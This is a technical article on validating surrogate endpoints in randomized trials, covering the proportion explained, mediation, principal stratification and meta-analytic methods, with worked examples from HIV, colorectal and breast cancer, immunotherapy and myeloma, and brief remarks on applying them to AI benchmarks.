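The Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported that the US drug regulator had already approved HIV drugs based on surrogate markers. It also quoted zidovudine's manufacturer, which called the CD4 count a strong indicator of decline but "a less precise marker of a drug's efficacy". Statisticians had reached a similar view from trials in which the drugs did help but the rise in CD4 counts accounted for only part of the benefit. In 1993, Choi, Lagakos and colleagues described CD4 cells as an "incomplete surrogate" for progression in symptom-free people on zidovudine.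 *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) applies that phrase to any surrogate that explains less than the whole treatment effect.

### Calculating the proportion explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, estimate the treatment effect twice from the same trial. The first regression predicts T from treatment alone and gives the effect β. The second also includes S and gives β_S, the effect that remains among patients with the same value of S. The proportion explained is

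PE = 1 − β_S/β.

PE is 1 if the independence condition holds, since β_S is then zero, and 0 if adjusting for S leaves the treatment effect unchanged. The calculation assumes that the remaining effect is the same at every level of S, so Freedman and colleagues first test for differences between levels and stop if they find any.

Suppose β is −0.50 and β_S is −0.20, both as logarithms of hazard ratios. Then PE = 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.6, so the surrogate explains 60 percent of the effect. This figure depends partly on the choice of scale. Measured as a percentage reduction in the hazard, the drug's effect is 39 percent before adjustment and 18 percent after it, so the surrogate explains 54 percent. Freedman and colleagues give an example with a larger effect, where the surrogate explains 50 percent on one scale and 73 percent on another, and they admit that researchers often have no good reason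 to prefer either scale.

PE is a ratio of two uncertain estimates, and the usual way to find its confidence interval is Fieller's theorem. Take any candidate value r for the true ratio β_S/β. If r is right, then the estimate of β_S − rβ should be close to zero. Its variance is var(β_S) − 2r·cov(β, β_S) + r²·var(β). The 95 percent interval contains every r for which

(β_S − rβ)² ≤ 1.96² × [var(β_S) − 2r·cov(β, β_S) + r²·var(β)].

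Solving the quadratic gives the limits for r, and subtracting them from 1 gives the limits for PE.

Suppose both estimates in the example have a standard error of 0.20. They are highly correlated because they come from the same patients. A correlation of 0.9 gives a covariance of 0.036. The limits for r are −1.55 and 0.76, so the interval for PE runs from 0.24 to 2.55. The drug's effect on T is statistically significant in this trial, but the surrogate could explain anywhere from about a quarter of it to all of it. The next table repeats the calculation with smaller standard errors and the same correlation.

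| Standard error of each estimate | Size of β in standard errors | 95% interval for PE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.24 to 2.55 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 0.35 to 1.16 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.49 to 0.75 |

The last row requires about 16 times as many patients as the first. If β is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the interval is unbounded, because β is the denominator of the proportion explained and the data are consistent with it being zero.

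Freedman and colleagues had the same problem with real data from a trial in which 3,806 men with high cholesterol took cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. The drug's effect on heart disease was −0.261, and adjusting for cholesterol after one year halved it to −0.131. The estimated PE was therefore 0.50, with an interval from 0.07 to 5.91.

### How strong the treatment effect must be

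Freedman and colleagues concluded from such calculations that a reasonably precise PE requires a treatment effect at least four times its standard error. If the surrogate explains the whole treatment effect, the correlation is 0.9, and the effect is four standard errors, researchers have a 92 percent chance of showing that PE is above one half, but only a 25 percent chance of showing that it is above three quarters. Even with an effect of eight standard errors, the chance of showing that PE is above three quarters is 73 percent.

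Few trials produce such clear effects. Researchers often plan a trial to have a 90 percent chance of reaching significance, which means expecting an effect of about 3.2 standard errors. They would need about one and a half times as many patients to expect an effect of four standard errors, and about six times as many to expect eight.

Buyse and Molenberghs object that researchers who know a treatment's effect on T that precisely no longer need a surrogate for it. As with the test of Prentice's condition, the result is useful only if it carries over to other treatments. Freedman himself later ran simulations of the method. In *Confidence intervals and statistical power of the 'Validation' ratio for surrogate or intermediate endpoints* (2001), he expected it to be of limited use in clinical trials and more useful in epidemiology, where studies that follow large populations often find much stronger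 effects.

### Why PE is not a proportion

The intervals above extend past 1, which a true proportion could never do. More data would not necessarily fix this, because the quantity itself can lie outside that range. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, show why with a linear model. Let Z be 1 for treated patients and 0 for controls, and write

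S = μ_S + αZ + ε_S
T = μ_T + βZ + ε_T

Here α and β are the treatment effects on S and T. The terms ε_S and ε_T are each patient's deviations from their treatment group's averages, with variances σ_SS and σ_TT and covariance σ_ST.

Among patients on the same treatment, someone whose S is one unit above average has a T that is σ_ST/σ_SS units above average. The best prediction of ε_T from S is therefore (σ_ST/σ_SS)·(S − μ_S − αZ). Substituting this into the equation for T and collecting the terms in Z gives the adjusted treatment effect:

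β_S = β − (σ_ST/σ_SS)·α.

Putting that into the definition of PE gives

PE = (σ_ST/σ_SS)·α/β.

The numerator, (σ_ST/σ_SS)·α, is the effect on T predicted from the drug's effect on S, assuming that a change in S caused by the drug changes T by as much as T differs between patients with the same difference in S. PE is therefore the predicted effect divided by the actual effect, and it can exceed 1 or be negative. Suppose each extra unit of S is associated with half a month of extra life, and a drug raises S by 4 units, so the predicted gain is 2 months. If patients actually gain 3 months, PE is 0.67. If a side effect cuts the gain to 1 month, PE is 2. If the side effect is bad enough that patients lose a month overall, as in the surrogate paradox, PE is −2.

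When the actual effect is close to zero, PE can take almost any value. In Concorde, the hazard ratio for AIDS or death was 1.01. Suppose the higher CD4 counts should have cut the hazard by 10 percent. PE would be about −10. If the hazard ratio had been 0.99, a difference much too small for the trial to measure, PE would have been about +10.

Such values occur in practice. Molenberghs and colleagues estimated a PE of 1.34 in four ovarian cancer trials. They also estimated a PE of −0.94, with an infinitely wide interval, in a schizophrenia trial that compared taking a daily dose all at once with splitting it in two. The trial was designed to show that the two schedules were equivalent, so there was hardly any effect to explain.

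Measurement error can also lower PE. If random error doubles the variance of S without changing its covariance with T, PE falls by half even though the drug and the disease are the same. CD4 counts and cholesterol both fluctuate within a patient, so a single reading tends to make either look like a worse surrogate than it is.

### Comparing patients after treatment has changed them

β_S compares patients matched on something the drug has already changed, so it loses some of the protection of randomization, as does the test of Prentice's independence condition.

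This can make a useless surrogate look perfect. Suppose underlying health, H, raises both S and T, and S itself has no influence on T:

S = 2Z + H + random noise
T = Z + H

Let H and the noise be independent, each with a variance of 1. The drug improves T by 1 unit, none of it through S. But half the variance of S comes from H, so among patients on the same treatment, each extra unit of S is associated with an extra half unit of T. PE is then 0.5 × 2/1 = 1, even though the drug has no effect through S. This happens because a treated patient who matches an untreated patient on S has, on average, an H that is 1 unit lower, which exactly cancels the drug's benefit in the comparison. A larger trial would not correct the error, because the estimate would only tend to get closer to 1.

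**Mediation analysis** is one response. It asks what would happen to T if researchers could control treatment and surrogate separately. Write S(1) and S(0) for a patient's surrogate with and without the drug, and T(z, s) for the outcome if treatment were z and the surrogate were s. The effect divides into two parts:

- The indirect effect is the average of T(1, S(1)) − T(1, S(0)). Everyone takes the drug, and only the surrogate changes.
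- The direct effect is the average of T(1, S(0)) − T(0, S(0)). The surrogate stays at its untreated value, and only the drug changes.

The two parts add up to the total effect, so the indirect effect divided by the total is the share that passes through S. That share is zero in the last example.

Nobody can observe T(1, S(0)), the outcome of a patient who takes the drug but keeps the surrogate value they would have had without it, so researchers must estimate it under assumptions. Besides relying on randomization, they must assume that they have measured every trait that affects both S and T. The standard analysis also assumes that the treatment does not affect any of those traits. In the example, measuring H would be enough to get the right answer. With zidovudine, the assumption that treatment does not affect these traits is hard to defend, because the drug suppresses the virus, and the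 amount of virus affects both the CD4 count and the risk of AIDS.

In 2002 Frangakis and Rubin proposed **principal stratification**, which does not require imagining that researchers could set the surrogate to any value they chose. It groups patients by the pair S(0) and S(1), the surrogate values they would have without and with the drug. A patient's pair does not depend on which treatment they receive, so researchers can treat it like age or sex, and comparisons of treated and untreated patients within a group are still randomized. According to *Informed decision‐making*, S is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no effect on T among people whose S it would not change. Frangakis and Rubin also required S to predict T well in future studies that measure only S.

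Researchers can observe each patient's CD4 count on the drug or on placebo, but not both. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients on placebo have low counts, compared with 400 of 1,000 on the drug. If researchers assume that the drug never lowers anyone's count (monotonicity), then in each group 400 patients would have a low count either way, 400 would have a high count either way, and the drug would raise the other 200 from low to high.

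Suppose 56 of the 400 low-count patients on the drug die, or 14 percent. All 400 would have had low counts on placebo too. On placebo, 90 of the 600 low-count patients die, but those 600 include the 200 whose counts the drug would have raised. The comparable 400 could account for anywhere from none to all of the 90 deaths, so their risk could be anywhere from 0 to 22.5 percent. The drug could therefore be either harming or helping people whose counts it does not change.

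Researchers can narrow that range with further assumptions, for instance by predicting the missing value from traits they recorded before treatment. The problem is easier in vaccine trials. If people have no immune response to a germ before vaccination, everyone's S(0) is zero, and researchers only need to work out how the placebo group would have responded to the vaccine. They can vaccinate that group at the end of the trial and measure the response.

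### Later versions of PE

Other statisticians kept the proportion but changed how they calculate it. One weakness of the original method is that its two regression models may be incompatible. For example, if the drug multiplies the hazard by a constant factor among patients with the same S, it generally will not do so among all patients together. In *A measure of the proportion of treatment effect explained by a surrogate marker*, Wang and Taylor (2002) proposed alternatives that need fewer assumptions and allow more flexible models.

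The later versions estimate how much of the treatment effect would remain if the treated group had the same distribution of S as the control group. Suppose 60 percent of controls have low CD4 counts and a 30 percent risk of death, and the other 40 percent have high counts and a 10 percent risk. Their overall risk is 22 percent. On the drug, 40 percent have low counts and a 25 percent risk, and 60 percent have high counts and an 8 percent risk, so the overall risk is 14.8 percent. The drug's total effect is therefore a reduction of 7.2 percentage points.

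Applying the treated patients' risks to the controls' mix of counts gives 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 8 = 18.2 percent. The remaining effect is 22 − 18.2 = 3.8 points, so the change in CD4 counts explains 3.4 of the 7.2 points, or 47 percent. This calculation needs no regression, and it allows the drug's remaining effect to differ between people with low and high counts. For a continuous surrogate, researchers can estimate a smooth curve of risk against S in each group instead of assuming a straight line.

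Under Wang and Taylor's three conditions for ruling out the surrogate paradox, the result also lies between 0 and 1. But it is still a ratio with the total effect in the denominator, so it is unstable when that effect is small. It also still compares patients by a reading taken after treatment, and would again equal 1 in the example with underlying health.

### Relative effect and adjusted association

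Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing PE with two separate measures. The relative effect, RE = β/α, is the treatment effect on T for each unit of effect on S. The adjusted association measures how closely S and T agree among patients on the same treatment. In the linear model it is the correlation ρ_Z = σ_ST/√(σ_SS·σ_TT). Rewriting the earlier formula in these terms gives

PE = ρ_Z·√(σ_TT/σ_SS)/RE.

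PE is therefore the product of a quantity that describes treatment effects, one that describes individual patients, and a ratio of variances that is irrelevant to the surrogate's quality.

Their example is a trial of interferon for an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. The true endpoint, T, was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the surrogate, S, was losing at least two lines after six months. The drug was harmful, to almost the same degree on both measures. Of the 87 patients on interferon, 47 had the six-month loss and 47 had the one-year loss. Of the 103 patients on placebo, 38 had the six-month loss and 39 had the one-year loss.

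| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval | 95% interval with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion explained | 0.45 | −0.30 to 4.35 | 0.22 to 0.75 |
| Relative effect | 0.94 | 0.20 to 3.15 | 0.73 to 1.20 |
| Adjusted association (odds ratio) | 18.5 | 8.9 to 38.8 | not given |

A researcher who saw only the PE would probably reject this surrogate, even though the relative effect is close to 1 and patients with the early loss had about 18 times the odds of the later loss. Of the three measures, an ordinary trial can usefully estimate only the adjusted association, because every patient contributes to it whether or not the treatment works.

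The relative effect is the easiest of these measures to apply to AI benchmarks, because PE and the adjusted association need both S and T from the same individuals, which benchmarks usually cannot provide.

A researcher would also use the relative effect to predict a new drug's effect on T from its effect on S. This prediction assumes that the two effects are proportional, so that half the effect on S brings half the effect on T. Researchers can check that assumption only against other trials, because one trial supplies a single pair of effects, and a straight line through the origin will fit any single pair. Buyse and Molenberghs concluded that pooling individual patients' data from several randomized trials would often be the best way to validate a surrogate.

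## Progression-free survival in cancer: comparing effects across many trials

Cancer research is well suited to comparing effects across trials because researchers have tested many similar drugs in randomized trials and recorded both a quick outcome and survival. The quick outcome is usually progression-free survival (PFS), the time from randomization until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. Progression means that scans show tumours have grown by a set amount or new ones have appeared. The true endpoint is overall survival, the time from randomization until death from any cause.

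*Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than a third of the trials behind FDA marketing approvals between 2009 and 2013 used progression-free survival (PFS) as a primary endpoint. Trials can measure effects on PFS sooner than effects on overall survival, and treatments that patients receive after progression cannot affect PFS. Researchers often cite PFS as a successful surrogate in advanced colorectal cancer and a failed one in breast cancer.

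### Colorectal and breast cancer

*Progression-free survival is a surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2007) uses individual patients' data from ten trials. All ten compared fluorouracil plus leucovorin, a standard chemotherapy, with either fluorouracil alone or another drug, raltitrexed. By six months, 57 percent of patients had progressed or died, and by twelve months, 52 percent had died.

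For each trial, the researchers estimated one hazard ratio for PFS and one for death. They calculated how closely the logarithms of these hazard ratios correlated across trials. (On a logarithmic scale, halving a hazard and doubling it are equal and opposite effects.) *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) added ten trials in early disease, where surgeons can remove the tumour. The surrogate in those trials is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies.

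*Evaluation of Tumor Response, Disease Control, Progression-Free Survival, and Time to Progression* (Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues, 2008) applied the same approach to advanced breast cancer. Its eleven trials compared two families of chemotherapy drugs, taxanes and anthracyclines, alone or in combination.

| Cancer | Trials (patients) | Correlation between S and T across patients | Correlation between effects on S and T across trials (95% interval) |
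|---|---|---|---|
| Early colorectal | 10 (10,255) | 0.96 | 0.94 (0.87 to 1.01) |
| Advanced colorectal | 10 (3,089) | 0.82 | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |
| Advanced colorectal, without one trial | 9 (2,939) | not given | 0.74 (0.44 to 1.04) |
| Advanced breast | 11 (3,953) | 0.69 | 0.48 (−0.34 to 1.30) |

No correlation can exceed 1. Some of the intervals do so because the method that produced them is approximate.

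The evidence is weaker than it sounds for the usual view that PFS is highly predictive in advanced colorectal cancer and has little validity in breast cancer, which the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) repeats. In colorectal cancer, the correlation of 0.99 depends on one 150-patient trial that showed extreme benefits on both outcomes. The researchers found nothing wrong with the trial, so they did not think they could justify excluding it.

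That trial also affects the size of the predicted benefit. With all ten trials, the fitted line was

log(HR for death) = 0.03 + 0.81 × log(HR for PFS).

A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.77 for PFS would then have a predicted hazard ratio of 0.83 for death. A robust regression, which limits the influence of outlying trials, gave a lower slope of 0.45 and an intercept of 0.04. The same drug's predicted hazard ratio for death would be 0.93, so the expected benefit shrinks by more than half.

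In breast cancer, the interval from −0.34 to 1.30 includes both 0 (no relationship) and 1 (a perfect one). Burzykowski and colleagues called it too wide to be informative. Here too, one trial has a large influence. It compared paclitaxel (a taxane) with doxorubicin (an anthracycline) in 331 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.69 for PFS but only 1.08 for death. The simple correlation between the published hazard ratios, on the log scale, is 0.67 across all eleven trials and 0.84 without that one. These correlations don't account for error in the hazard ratios, so they are not comparable with the 0.48 in the table, but they show that the difference between the two cancers could partly reflect which trials were available.

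The colorectal result did pass a further check. In 2007 Buyse and colleagues used the ten older trials to predict the effects on survival in three newer ones, which had 1,263 patients and added irinotecan or oxaliplatin to the standard chemotherapy. All the observed effects fell within the 95 percent prediction intervals. Three successes are encouraging, although wide prediction intervals make such a check easier to pass.

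### The approval and withdrawal of bevacizumab

Bevacizumab blocks a signal that tumours use to grow blood vessels. In 2008 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because it improved PFS. The main evidence was E2100, a trial that added bevacizumab to paclitaxel. Median PFS rose from about 6 months to about 12, with a hazard ratio of 0.60. The hazard ratio for death was 0.88, a difference that could have been due to chance.

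Later trials found a smaller improvement in PFS than expected and no improvement in survival, as Belin and colleagues recount. The FDA withdrew the breast cancer approval in 2011.

Part of the problem was that the first trial overestimated the drug's effect on PFS, which can happen with any endpoint, even a perfect surrogate. The other part was inferring a survival benefit from the effect on PFS. From E2100's hazard ratio of 0.60 for PFS, the colorectal line would have predicted a hazard ratio of 0.68 for death, a much larger survival benefit than the trial found.

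Researchers had no good reason to apply that line to a different cancer and a different type of drug, and they had no reliable line for breast cancer either. The eleven-trial analysis, published in the year of the approval, could not rule out a correlation of zero between the two effects. It also included only chemotherapy trials, so even a strong correlation would have been uncertain evidence about bevacizumab.

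### A model with two levels

In 1997 Daniels and Hughes proposed evaluating surrogates by comparing treatment effects across trials, using CD4 counts in HIV trials as their example. In 2000 Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, developed a model that separates differences between patients from differences between trials.

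The first level describes patients within a trial. For patient j in trial i,

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i·Z_ij + ε_Sij
T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i·Z_ij + ε_Tij

These are the equations from the discussion of the proportion explained, except that each trial now has its own control-group averages, μ_Si and μ_Ti, and its own treatment effects, α_i on the surrogate and β_i on the true endpoint. The ε terms, their variances and their covariance are as before.

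The second level describes how the treatment effects vary from trial to trial:

α_i = α + a_i
β_i = β + b_i

Here α and β are the average effects across all trials, and a_i and b_i are trial i's departures from them. The departures have variances d_aa and d_bb and covariance d_ab. The covariance is positive if drugs with an unusually large effect on S also tend to have an unusually large effect on T. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) also lets the control-group averages vary and uses the surrogate's average to improve the prediction, but the simpler version shows how the method works.

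Each level has its own R²:

- Individual-level R² = σ_ST²/(σ_SS·σ_TT). It measures how well a patient's S predicts the same patient's T, after allowing for treatment and trial.
- Trial-level R² = d_ab²/(d_aa·d_bb). It measures how well a trial's effect on S predicts its effect on T.

The individual-level measure is the square of the adjusted association from the previous section. The trial-level measure replaces the relative effect, which came from a single trial.

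Suppose researchers measure effects as reductions in the log hazard. Across past trials, the average reduction is 0.25 for S and 0.20 for T, with d_aa = 0.0625, d_bb = 0.05 and d_ab = 0.05. Trial-level R² is then 0.05²/(0.0625 × 0.05) = 0.8. For a new trial with effect α_0 on the surrogate, the predicted effect on the true endpoint is

β + (d_ab/d_aa)·(α_0 − α) = 0.20 + 0.8·(α_0 − 0.25) = 0.8·α_0.

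A drug that reduces the log hazard for S by 0.35 should therefore reduce it for T by about 0.28. The remaining variance is (1 − R²)·d_bb = 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the true effect on T will typically differ from the prediction by about 0.10.

*Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* points out that the original model assumes normally distributed outcomes. But survival times are rarely normal, and some patients are still alive when a trial ends. In the colorectal and breast cancer studies, the researchers therefore used hazard models in the first stage and linked each patient's PFS and survival with a copula, a function that describes how two outcomes vary together. They expressed the individual-level association as a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of patients' times. In the second stage, they still fitted a straight line to the trials' log hazard ratios.

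### When S predicts patients' outcomes but not drugs' effects

A small invented data set shows how much the two measures can differ. It has four trials, each with three control and three treated patients. Each patient has two numbers, months to progression followed by months to death.

| Trial | Control patients | Treated patients | Effect on S | Effect on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/9, 6/15, 9/21 | 4/11, 7/17, 10/23 | +1 | +2 |
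| B | 3/9, 6/15, 9/21 | 5/10, 8/16, 11/22 | +2 | +1 |
| C | 3/9, 6/15, 9/21 | 6/10, 9/16, 12/22 | +3 | +1 |
| D | 3/9, 6/15, 9/21 | 7/11, 10/17, 13/23 | +4 | +2 |

Within every treatment group, a patient whose cancer progresses three months later lives exactly six months longer, so individual-level R² is 1. But the drug in trial D delays progression four times as long as the drug in trial A and adds the same two months of life. Across the four trials, the effects on S and T are uncorrelated, so trial-level R² is 0. Someone who plotted all 24 patients on one graph would find an R² of 0.83 and could easily conclude that S was a good surrogate.

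A similar pattern occurred in advanced colorectal cancer, where the surrogate was tumour response, meaning substantial shrinkage. Patients whose tumours responded lived significantly longer, and some treatments had highly significant effects on response. But Buyse and colleagues reported in 2008 that treatments' effects on response were very poorly correlated with their effects on survival. One possible explanation is that patients with less aggressive cancers both respond better and live longer.

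Trial-level R² can also be higher than individual-level R². Molenberghs treats the 36 centres of the interferon eye trial as separate trials and finds a trial-level R² of 0.69 and an individual-level R² of 0.48. A noisy measurement can produce this pattern, because random errors make individual patients hard to predict but largely average out when researchers compare whole groups.

In 2008 Buyse and colleagues thought an acceptable surrogate probably needs some minimum association at both the individual and trial levels. They noted that the individual-level association is useful for managing patients, and the trial-level association for predicting a treatment's benefit.

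### The surrogate threshold effect

A trial-level R² does not show whether a particular drug has had a large enough effect. Gail and colleagues raised this objection in 2000, according to Sofeu and Rondeau's *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (2020). Prediction is perfect only when R² equals 1, which never happens in practice, and the theory sets no minimum acceptable value, although some agencies have set cut-offs.

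Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed an easier measure to use: the smallest effect on S for which the 95 percent prediction interval for the effect on T excludes zero. On a graph of the trials, it is the point where the edge of the prediction band crosses the line of no effect on T.

In the example above, the predicted effect on T is 0.8 times the effect on S, with a prediction standard deviation of 0.10. For an effect of s on the surrogate, the lower prediction limit for T is

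0.8·s − 1.96 × 0.10.

This equals zero when s = 0.196/0.8 = 0.245. A reduction of 0.245 in the log hazard is a hazard ratio of e^(−0.245), or about 0.78. A drug with that hazard ratio for PFS would have a predicted hazard ratio of 0.82 for death, with the upper end of the interval at 1.00. A drug with a smaller effect on PFS might still prolong life, but researchers could not predict that with the required confidence.

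This calculation assumes that the researchers know the new drug's effect on S exactly. If they estimate it from a trial with 400 progressions or deaths, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.10. The variance of the prediction then rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.8² × 0.01 = 0.0164, and the threshold becomes a hazard ratio of 0.73. A simpler but stricter rule in the 2008 colorectal paper requires the whole confidence interval for the effect on S to lie beyond the original threshold, which in this trial would mean an estimated hazard ratio of about 0.64.

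Gail and colleagues also objected that adding patients makes a surrogate's prediction more precise only up to a point. In the example, even with unlimited data on S, the predicted effect on survival would have a standard deviation of 0.10. A trial that counts 400 deaths estimates that effect about as precisely, and a trial with more deaths estimates it more precisely. The surrogate threshold effect measures how large a drug's effect on S must be to make up for this limit, but does not remove it.

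In early colorectal cancer, the estimated threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93, so a modest effect on disease-free survival would be enough. In advanced disease it was 0.86 with all ten trials and 0.77 without the influential one. Buyse and colleagues wrote in 2008 that several recently approved drugs had achieved hazard ratios of around 0.8 for PFS. A drug with a hazard ratio of exactly 0.80 would meet the first threshold and miss the second, so the prediction of a survival benefit would depend on whether researchers included a trial of 150 patients. (Schultzberg adapts the threshold idea to changes in AI products.)

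### Noisy effects and few trials

Each trial's hazard ratios are estimates. With 200 deaths, the standard error of a log hazard ratio is about 0.14, as large as many real treatment effects. Random error usually weakens a correlation, but here it can also strengthen one because the estimates for S and T come from the same patients. If the treated group happens to include more people with slow-growing cancers, the drug will look better on both outcomes.

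Suppose the true effects on S and T are unrelated, and each varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.10. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.14 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the estimated effects will have a correlation of about 0.53. Adding more trials of the same size would make that figure more precise but would not bring it closer to the true correlation of zero.

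Burzykowski and colleagues criticized an earlier breast cancer study by Hackshaw and colleagues for ignoring this problem. Hackshaw's group used published summaries of 13 trials and found a correlation of 0.87 between effects on PFS and effects on survival, compared with 0.48 in the 11-trial analysis. The two analyses used different trials, so the error may not account for the whole gap.

The main remedy is to estimate the size and correlation of the errors from individual patients' data and correct for them at the second stage. This makes the estimated association less biased but also less certain. Sofeu and Rondeau report that the calculation often fails to converge, and they offer software that fits both levels at once to reduce such failures. Benchmarks may have an advantage, because if a developer scores a system on test questions and measures outcomes among separate users, the two sampling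 errors are independent and will tend to weaken the association instead of creating a false one.

Many cancer researchers do not have the data to make the correction. Belin and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of PFS as a surrogate for survival. Of the 83 that combined trials, only 18 had individual patients' data. In 39 studies, researchers correlated outcome levels such as median PFS and median survival, which can rise and fall together even if the treatment effects do not. Forty-seven studies concluded that PFS was a good surrogate, but 15 of them reported no quantitative result that met the reviewers' criteria for that conclusion.

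The number of trials also limits how precisely the correlation can be estimated. If researchers knew each trial's effects exactly and found a correlation of 0.7 across ten trials, the 95 percent interval would still run from about 0.13 to 0.92. Adding thousands of patients to those trials would not narrow it. With forty trials, the interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.83.

The trials must also include a range of effects. If no drug has much effect on survival, the surrogate has almost nothing to predict, and the differences between trials are mostly error. Burzykowski and colleagues thought this could explain their uncertain result, because taxanes had minimal effects on survival. An earlier colorectal study had the same problem. It used two trials of interferon, which had no overall effect on PFS or survival, and found a very poor correlation between the effects on PFS and on survival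 across treatment sites.

Leave-one-out prediction checks whether the fitted line depends too heavily on individual trials. Researchers remove each trial in turn, fit the line to the others, predict the removed trial's effect on T from its effect on S, and compare the prediction with the observed effect. If the line fits well only because of one extreme trial, the prediction for that trial will be poor. But the removed trial is usually similar to the others, so accurate predictions are only weak evidence that the line would hold for a new type of drug.

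### Treatment after progression

PFS stops at progression, but the treatments patients receive afterward can change how long they live. Suppose a drug adds four months of life, and half the control group receives it after progression and also gains four months. The difference in average survival falls to two months, even though the drug's effect on PFS is unchanged.

This may explain the outlying breast cancer trial. Median PFS was 4.1 months on paclitaxel and 7.4 months on doxorubicin, but median survival was 16.0 and 18.1 months, respectively. The trial had a crossover design, in which patients could switch to the other drug after progression. Many in both groups could therefore receive both drugs, in opposite orders, so a large difference in PFS need not have led to a similar difference in survival.

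Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such cases. If the question is whether a drug works against the tumour, the later treatments hide its effect on survival. Others ask whether patients live longer when they start with that drug, and they include the effect of later treatments because patients outside the trial will get them too. On this second view, PFS should predict a small difference in survival, and it is misleading if it suggests a large one.

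The relationship between PFS and survival can also change as care improves. *Progression-free survival is a surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer* used trials from a period when half the patients died within a year. Colorectal patients later lived longer and had more treatments available after progression, so *Individual patient data analysis of progression free survival* (2015) re-examined the surrogate in newer trials and found only a modest correlation.

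### One class of drug or several

The older colorectal trials all tested chemotherapy. Buyse and colleagues warned in 2008 that newer biological drugs work in substantially different ways, and suggested checking the relationship again in trials of those drugs. Such checks matter for immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack a tumour, because tumours sometimes appear to grow before they shrink. A scan may therefore count a patient as having progressed when the treatment is working.

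*Heterogeneity of progression-free survival surrogacy by sex in randomized trials testing immunotherapy* (Pagan, Sala and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 lung cancer trials, one of which supplied two comparisons. Across all 21 comparisons, trial-level R² was 0.49. It rose to 0.69 when the analysis allowed for whether patients received immunotherapy alone or with chemotherapy.

That adjustment may have helped because the two types of treatment affected PFS and survival differently. In all ten comparisons that added immunotherapy to chemotherapy, the treatment improved PFS more than survival. In six of the eleven comparisons of immunotherapy alone, the hazard ratio for death was better than the one for PFS. In one of these, pembrolizumab had a hazard ratio of 0.84 for PFS and 0.70 for death. A single line fitted to both types of treatment would tend to predict too much survival benefit for the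 combination and too little for immunotherapy alone.

Pagan and colleagues also found an adjusted R² of 0.77 in men and 0.31 in women, and concluded that PFS is a robust surrogate only in men. That seems premature because the trials included 7,528 men and 3,008 women, which made the women's hazard ratios much noisier. The analysis gave larger groups more weight but did not correct for estimation errors in the hazard ratios, so noise alone could have lowered the women's R². The intervals for men (0.56 to 0.89) and women (0.03 to 0.63) also overlap slightly.

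Analysing each class separately makes the trials more alike but leaves fewer of them. Each treatment type has ten or eleven comparisons, about as many as the colorectal study, where a single trial could move the correlation from 0.74 to 0.99. A new class of drug has no past trials, so researchers must either assume that a relationship found in other classes applies or wait for survival data.

### Surrogate indices and the next trial

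The standard method works with one surrogate measurement, but researchers often have several. Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, extend it by combining them into a surrogate index. The procedure has three main steps:

1. Using individual patients' data, fit a model that predicts T from the surrogate measurements and traits recorded before treatment. The model can be a flexible machine-learning method.
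2. Give every patient a predicted value of T, and treat that prediction as the surrogate.
3. Estimate the treatment effect on the index and on T in each trial, and calculate the trial-level association as before.

Stijven and Gilbert apply this method to COVID-19 vaccines, with antibody measurements as the surrogates and symptomatic infection as the true endpoint. They prove that, under certain conditions, the index has the highest trial-level association of any single number calculated from the same measurements. They also show under what conditions the confidence intervals remain valid when researchers build and evaluate the index on the same data.

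Earlier methods used a surrogate index to estimate a treatment's effect on T in a trial where T was not observed. This required strong assumptions, including Prentice's condition that the treatment's whole effect on T passes through the surrogate. Stijven and Gilbert instead compare the index with real outcomes in many trials, so an index that predicts patients' outcomes well but treatment effects badly will have a low trial-level association. But the method's first step needs S and T from the same people, which would make it hard to apply to AI benchmarks.

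Combining measurements still requires assuming that the next trial resembles the past ones. In Stijven and Gilbert's formal version of this assumption, the available trials are independent random draws from a population of possible trials, and the next trial comes from the same population. Their example is the population of all large COVID-19 vaccine trials that researchers could have run in 2020 and 2021. They admit that this population is vague, but it determines where the conclusions apply. A strong association in this population could justify using antibodies to judge another vaccine of the same kind, but not one with a different mechanism or one tested against different variants.

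Drug trials are not a random sample, because companies choose which drugs to test partly on the basis of earlier results. Once regulators accept a surrogate, companies also have a reason to favour drugs that improve it. The next trial may then differ from past ones in ways that affect the link between S and T. As with Prentice's conditions, researchers must measure T to confirm that the old relationship still holds.

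## Residual disease in myeloma: how a regulator accepted a surrogate

In April 2024 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers whether it could approve drugs for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, based on a test for leftover cancer cells. Two research groups had spent years pooling trials to measure how well the test predicted patients' outcomes. The trial-level associations were too weak for the FDA to call the test a validated surrogate. The committee still voted 12 to 0 in favor of using it for accelerated approval, a provisional route with a lower standard of evidence.

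### Why myeloma trials needed a faster endpoint

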